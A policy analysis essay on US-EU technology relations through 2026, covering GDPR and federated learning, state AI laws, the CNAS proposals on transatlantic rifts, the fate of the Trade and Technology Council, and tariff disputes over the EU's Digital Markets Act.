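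Nietsche writes that this would "ensure the integrity of data and uphold GDPR". It can help with GDPR compliance, but it doesn't guarantee compliance or data integrity. Someone who sees the parameters can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data or work out whether a particular person's record was in it. The finished model may also reproduce data it has memorised. Engineers can reduce these risks by combining the updates so that the server sees only their total, or by adding random noise that hides any one person's contribution, though noise usually makes the model less accurate.

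Federated learning also leaves some of the legal problems unsolved. The German employer still needs a lawful reason to train a model on its applicants' data, and if the parameters reveal personal information, sending them to America may still count as a transfer of personal data. The transatlantic conflict is also about what protection Europeans have once their data is in the United States. CNAS noted in the 2020 report that the EU's top court had struck down an earlier data agreement because American protections were inadequate. Federated learning can reduce how much data crosses the Atlantic, but it doesn't strengthen those protections. It may also make bias harder to find, because the company that runs the server can't inspect the applications.

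Governments have shown some interest in privacy-enhancing technologies. In December 2022, the United States and the EU promised a pilot project in healthcare, but 14 months later CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, saw little progress. The closest thing to Nietsche's accelerator fund may be a prize challenge described by Montiel and Lekas, which the United States launched in 2021 with the United Kingdom, which had already left the EU. The Lisbon Council's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) still calls these tools a "great opportunity" to achieve the aims of the GDPR, but recommends that regulators clarify the rules faster and work more closely with companies.

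### The American patchwork in 2026

The US still does not have a unified approach. *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026) lists three state measures on advanced AI. California's SB 53 requires transparency from developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. New York's RAISE Act adds incident reporting, and Illinois lawmakers have passed SB 315, which requires independent safety audits. These measures focus on the developers of powerful models, whereas Nietsche wanted rules based on the risks of particular applications. They are closer to the EU's rules for general-purpose models and would do little to help the company with the hiring tool.

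President Trump has issued an executive order that aims to override state AI laws and cut funding to states that resist. If the order succeeded, American rules would become more uniform, mainly because there would be fewer of them. Nietsche wanted a common set of rules that Europe could work with. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

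### Is convergence worth the cost?

A US law modelled on the AI Act could bring compliance costs like those in Europe. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics argue the EU's "fixation on rules" may weaken its industry and drive away investment and talent. At the conference that Gundani-Charumbira summarises, the political scientist Andreas Jungherr called the GDPR's heavy compliance costs a warning to other countries. The EU concedes in this year's amendments that the AI Act has created "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

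The EU attributes that burden to late standards and late national authorities rather than to risk-based regulation itself. If this is right, Washington could adopt a risk-based law and avoid some of the cost by having the standards ready first. But the costs and savings would fall on different companies, which Nietsche doesn't address. The company selling its tool in New York and Munich might save money overall, because it has to meet the European requirements anyway. A competitor that sells only in New York would take on new duties without getting easier access to Europe in return. Compatible standards largely avoid this problem, since a company with no European customers could ignore them. This makes the joint report's proposal easier to defend than the brief's call for aligned regulation.

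The US and EU may also be closer on AI than people assume. Joseph Dunne, a public policy professor who spoke at the same conference, argued that both built their AI policies on concerns about trust, safety and competition with rivals. In Gundani-Charumbira's summary, NIST's framework and the AI Act "now rhyme more than they clash". Jungherr's institute surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about AI in the military and policing, and found German and American opinion broadly similar. This is decent evidence that voters would not oppose closer rules, though it covers only two uses of AI and doesn't show that people want the same laws.

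The Center for American Progress' *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* takes the opposite view, that the United States and Europe have "fundamentally different approaches to regulating technology". Both views can be right, because Dunne and Jungherr write mostly about concerns and attitudes, and the think tank about laws. The difference in law matters more for a company selling in both markets.

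Recent proposals for cooperation are narrower than Nietsche's. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) recommends regular dialogue, joint risk assessments and work in related areas where agreement is "more feasible", such as the market for older types of chips. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* argues that early alignment is most likely on children's safety and red lines for high-risk AI. The US and EU have already both acted against sexual deepfakes, though by different legal routes. In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, while the EU's new ban covers AI systems designed to make such images.

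## Managing the dispute between Washington and Brussels

Compatible standards would save companies money, but they wouldn't settle whether Europe may fine American platforms or how much American technology it should use. The 2022 joint report, *Lighting the Path*, comes closest to a plan for such disputes.

### The order of work

Under the plan, the United States and Europe should first align their approaches where they can, then manage the remaining disagreements, to clear the way for cooperation on research, talent and key technologies. The authors don't expect every disagreement to be resolved, so managing one presumably means keeping it from disrupting the rest of the relationship.

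This order is sensible but not strictly necessary. In 2022 the two sides jointly imposed export controls on Russia while still arguing about privacy, platforms and China. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, calls that response unprecedented.

Nietsche and colleagues name four rifts. In terms of the disputes of the time, they come to roughly this:

| Rift | What the two sides disagree about | Remedies in CNAS's summary |
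|---|---|---|
| Digital sovereignty | How far Europe should depend on American technology | None specifically |
| Competition policy | Whether to set rules for large platforms in advance or act after an abuse | A transatlantic policy group; start-up investors in competition talks |
| China | How far to restrict trade, investment and technology | None among the remedies for rifts, but later proposals on export controls and investment screening |
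| Privacy | How far to limit what companies and governments do with personal data | A US privacy law; common principles on government access; privacy-enhancing technologies |

### Privacy

More than half of Europe's data flows cross the Atlantic, according to CSIS's *Temporarily Shielded?*. The GDPR lets companies send personal data freely to a country outside the EU if the Commission finds that country's protections adequate. The EU's top court struck down such findings for the United States in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data.

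CNAS recommends that Congress pass a national privacy law. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argues that this would strengthen the case for finding American protections adequate and help defend that finding in court. This is probably true, but a law about what companies may do with customers' data might not restrict the intelligence agencies. CNAS makes a stronger domestic argument, that the American patchwork of privacy laws reduces the country's influence abroad and may make security risks harder to control. Congress considered comprehensive bills in 2022 and 2024 but passed neither.

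The second remedy deals with the agencies directly. CNAS wanted both sides to work through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to adopt common principles on government access to data. If Washington and Brussels accept the same limits on when police and spies can obtain data from companies, the Commission can more easily defend letting data flow to America.

In December 2022, four months after the report, OECD members and the EU adopted a non-binding declaration along the lines of this recommendation. The Atlantic Council's *More than Adequate* (2023) describes two related steps. President Biden signed an order in October 2022 to create a review court for data privacy within the Justice Department, and the Commission responded in December by proposing to find American protections adequate. The finding took effect in 2023. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025,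 and the challenger appealed.

The arrangement still depends on an executive order that a president can withdraw, so there is a good case for putting the same protections into a statute. The two sides also haven't settled how to share evidence for criminal cases. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) describes a roundtable on this question, prompted by new EU rules on electronic evidence that were due to apply from August.

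### Competition policy

A transatlantic competition group would let officials compare cases before the two sides committed to different views of a merger or a platform's conduct. But the Technology Competition Policy Dialogue, which Burwell (2022) describes, already brought together the Commission's competition department, the US Federal Trade Commission and the US Justice Department. CNAS doesn't specify in its summary what a new group would add.

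It would also have brought together the wrong people for the present dispute. American and European competition officials can agree on a good deal. In August 2024, for example, a US judge ruled in a Justice Department case that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The fiercest American objections to the DMA come from the White House, Congress and trade officials, and antitrust lawyers can't settle those objections among themselves.

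Start-up investors are presumably included because they know which markets a new company can enter and which ones a large platform has closed. They could tell regulators whether the rules are helping challengers, a question in which the platforms have an obvious stake. But investors have a stake too, since many make their money when a large platform buys a start-up. They may therefore want strict rules on how platforms treat small rivals and lenient ones on acquisitions.

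### Bringing in India

In *Operationalizing the United States, EU, and India Tech Triangle*, published a year after the joint report, Jorge and Nietsche (2023) propose widening technology coordination. They criticise the TTC for leaving Indo-Pacific countries out of its latest joint statement, and attribute its reluctance to work with the region partly to American and European differences over China. They argue that India could be a bridge because it already has a technology initiative with Washington and its own Trade and Technology Council with the EU.

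Jorge and Nietsche suggest starting with chip packaging, in which manufacturers enclose chips in protective casing. Much of this work takes place in China, and the American company Micron had just committed $1 billion to a packaging plant in India. They also propose joint quantum research, common standards for 6G mobile networks, and coordinated help for developing countries that want secure telecommunications. The Quad, a group of the United States, India, Japan and Australia, has a network for cooperation on standards, and they want European countries to join that network or link it to the TTC's system.

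The proposal is practical because none of these projects requires the US and the EU to agree about platform regulation, but for the same reason it does not help resolve the DMA dispute. The article acknowledges that India buys Russian arms, that its democracy has eroded, and that it had the most internet shutdowns of any country in 2022. India therefore fits awkwardly into the contest between democracies and autocracies that Nietsche described at the start of her standards brief. By late 2026 trade was another difficulty, because under new American proposals India would face a 17% tariff if it reaches a trade deal with Washington and 25% if it doesn't.

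### The premise

These proposals make most sense if both governments value their alliance against China more than winning their arguments about regulation. There was decent evidence for this in December 2022, when the officials who led the US-EU dialogue on China said that the two sides had "never been more aligned in our strategic outlooks". Burwell pointed out that this was a long way from regulatory alignment, but thought it gave them a reason to cooperate more on regulation.

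China, a rival to both sides, was also a source of mistrust between them. The Centre for European Reform (2023) reported a month later that the EU thought Washington was using China as a cover for protectionism, while Washington feared that European technology rules unfairly targeted its companies. American officials also thought some European countries were being opportunistic in their softer approach to China.

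Even if both governments do put China first, they can still disagree about who should give way for the sake of the alliance. Washington can argue that Europe should drop its cases against American companies, and Brussels that Washington should tolerate them.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration treats European digital regulation as a grievance in its own right. Vice President JD Vance attacked it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the administration accused Europe of "regulatory suffocation" in that year's National Security Strategy, as Clingendael's *All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace?* (2026) recounts. American officials call the DSA censorship, which the Commission denies. In December 2025, weeks after the DSA fine against X, the State Department announced visa bans on former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online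 hate and disinformation.

A trade deal in July 2025 partly eased the dispute by capping American tariffs on most European goods at 15%. It left the DMA and the DSA in place, and in August Trump threatened further tariffs over foreign digital rules. In June 2026 the EU nevertheless adopted the two regulations that carry out its tariff commitments (EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal*, 2026). That month Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries planning new taxes on digital services (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

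The DMA requires the Commission to evaluate the law every three years, and the first review, in April 2026, gave it an opportunity to propose changes. The Commission kept enforcing the law, and on 23 July it fined Google €890 million, more than the earlier fines on Apple and Meta combined. Feng (2026) reports in *Trump Threatens the EU With Huge Retaliatory Tariffs*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Google had favoured its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services in search results and restricted app developers from telling users about cheaper offers outside its Play store. The Commission gave the company 60 days to change its practices.

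Members of Congress had just urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). The day after the fine, he announced an investigation into Europe's treatment of American technology companies. He predicted that the penalties "will be entirely reversed" and that a "substantial" tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*).

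In October Washington explicitly refused to lower its tariffs on European steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report that Penfrat (2026) quotes. The April review had evidently not given the Americans what they wanted.

The latest tariff proposals have a different legal basis. On 25 November, US Trade Representative Greer's office (USTR, 2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies unfairly burdens American commerce. The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reports that the EU would face a 15% tariff, matching the cap in the 2025 deal, and that nothing takes effect until after a hearing on 25 January. According to Feng's *The Trump Administration Wields Section 301 Tariffs Again* (2026), the Commission denies that Europe is a source of structural overcapacity. On 1 December, Euronews'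 *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) described the trade deal as under pressure, with American duties on steel and aluminium reaching 50%.

These proposals are a good test of the premise even though they aren't about digital rules. Washington has long complained about Chinese overcapacity, and Europe might have been an ally on the issue. Instead the Americans put Europe on the same list as China. Gundermann argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* (2026) that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to solve the global problem. In August Washington had also accused Brussels of helping China evade tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026).

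Washington still distinguishes between them. China would pay 20% on top of duties of roughly 25% from Trump's first term. But the administration is clearly willing to strain the alliance to change European rules, so the premise no longer describes American policy well. A weaker version, that neither side wants a complete break, is easier to defend. The EU carried out its part of the trade deal despite the threats, and Washington kept to the 15% cap in its new proposals.

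### What became of the TTC

Nietsche had wanted Washington and Brussels to coordinate through the TTC, and for a time they did. According to SWP's *Advancing European Internal and External Digital Sovereignty* (2022), the EU proposed the TTC partly to reconcile the two sides' ideas of digital sovereignty. By the end of 2022, Schneider-Petsinger (2022) described it as the main platform for transatlantic cooperation. It helped coordinate export controls against Russia and produced the AI roadmap. In January 2024, CEPA's *Transatlantic Trade & Technology* (2024), based on more than a dozen interviews in Brussels and Washington, still described it as promising.

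The TTC's ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024 and appear not to have met since. Its founding statement left each side free to regulate as it chose, so the TTC could discuss the DMA but had no power to change it. It was also a political forum without a treaty, and it depended on both sides being willing to talk. The India proposal also loses an important mechanism, because it relied on linking the EU's council with India to the TTC.

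### Europe's technology sovereignty package

The rift over digital sovereignty has widened the most, and CNAS's summary offers no specific remedy for it. Burwell and Propp (2026) conclude in *Digital sovereignty* that American hostility has accelerated Europe's effort to depend less on both Silicon Valley and China. Frances Burwell had earlier been a panellist in a discussion that Nietsche co-moderated at the launch of the CNAS report.

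The EU's technology sovereignty package is part of this effort. In *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the law firm Steptoe expected the package to extend "Buy European" rules that favour European technology suppliers. It warned that this could shrink the European market for American companies and lower Europe's productivity. This dispute differs from the one over the DMA because American gatekeepers can comply with the DMA by changing their conduct, but can't easily become European suppliers.

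The German Marshall Fund's *A Transatlantic Tech Partnership* objects that the United States and China "are not interchangeable risks", because their political and legal systems are so different. Nietsche's texts suggest the same. But European governments have watched Washington tie steel tariffs to DMA enforcement, so they have some reason to worry about American suppliers too, even if they worry more about Chinese ones.

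### Three other approaches

Some Europeans think the EU should enforce its laws and refuse to bargain over them. Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, argues that Trump's aim is always to use tariffs to extract more concessions. The EU's experience with its laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains supports him. It had already scaled them back under pressure from businesses, and Washington still complained that it hadn't gone far enough. Nietsche agrees with this camp that Europe may hold American companies to account. But she and her CNAS colleagues wanted the two sides to discuss competition policy, and it is hard to say how far such talks could go before they became bargaining.

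American critics who consider the EU's rules discriminatory want Washington to resist them. The Washington Examiner's *Europe's 'digital sovereignty' is an attack against US innovators* repeats the charge of discrimination. CSIS's *The Europeans Are Coming* proposed the milder method of using the TTC's "early alert" mechanism to object to discriminatory legislation before it caused harm. That is close to Nietsche's approach, since she also wanted to handle disputes through the TTC and wanted Chinese companies to face the same scrutiny. Tariffs are much further from her approach. One trade specialist told Feng that they may fall mostly on European exporters that have little to do with technology, and so far they haven't stopped the Commission from enforcing the DMA.

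The third approach, limited agreements, is closest to the CNAS plan. The Centre for European Reform advised both sides to ease tensions because each was exaggerating the harm the other's policies would do. CEPA argues that only a transatlantic partnership can make the allies independent of China. The Atlantic Council is more cautious. It sees unpredictable American policy and European positions on China as barriers to closer cooperation on AI, and expects more progress in narrower areas where interests already overlap.

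The 2025 trade deal is the best evidence that limited agreements can work, but it also shows how narrow they may have to be. The tariff cap has survived so far because the two governments could agree on it without settling their dispute over the DMA. A wider agreement would require Washington to stop asking for softer enforcement or Brussels to offer it, and in early December 2026 neither seemed close to doing so.
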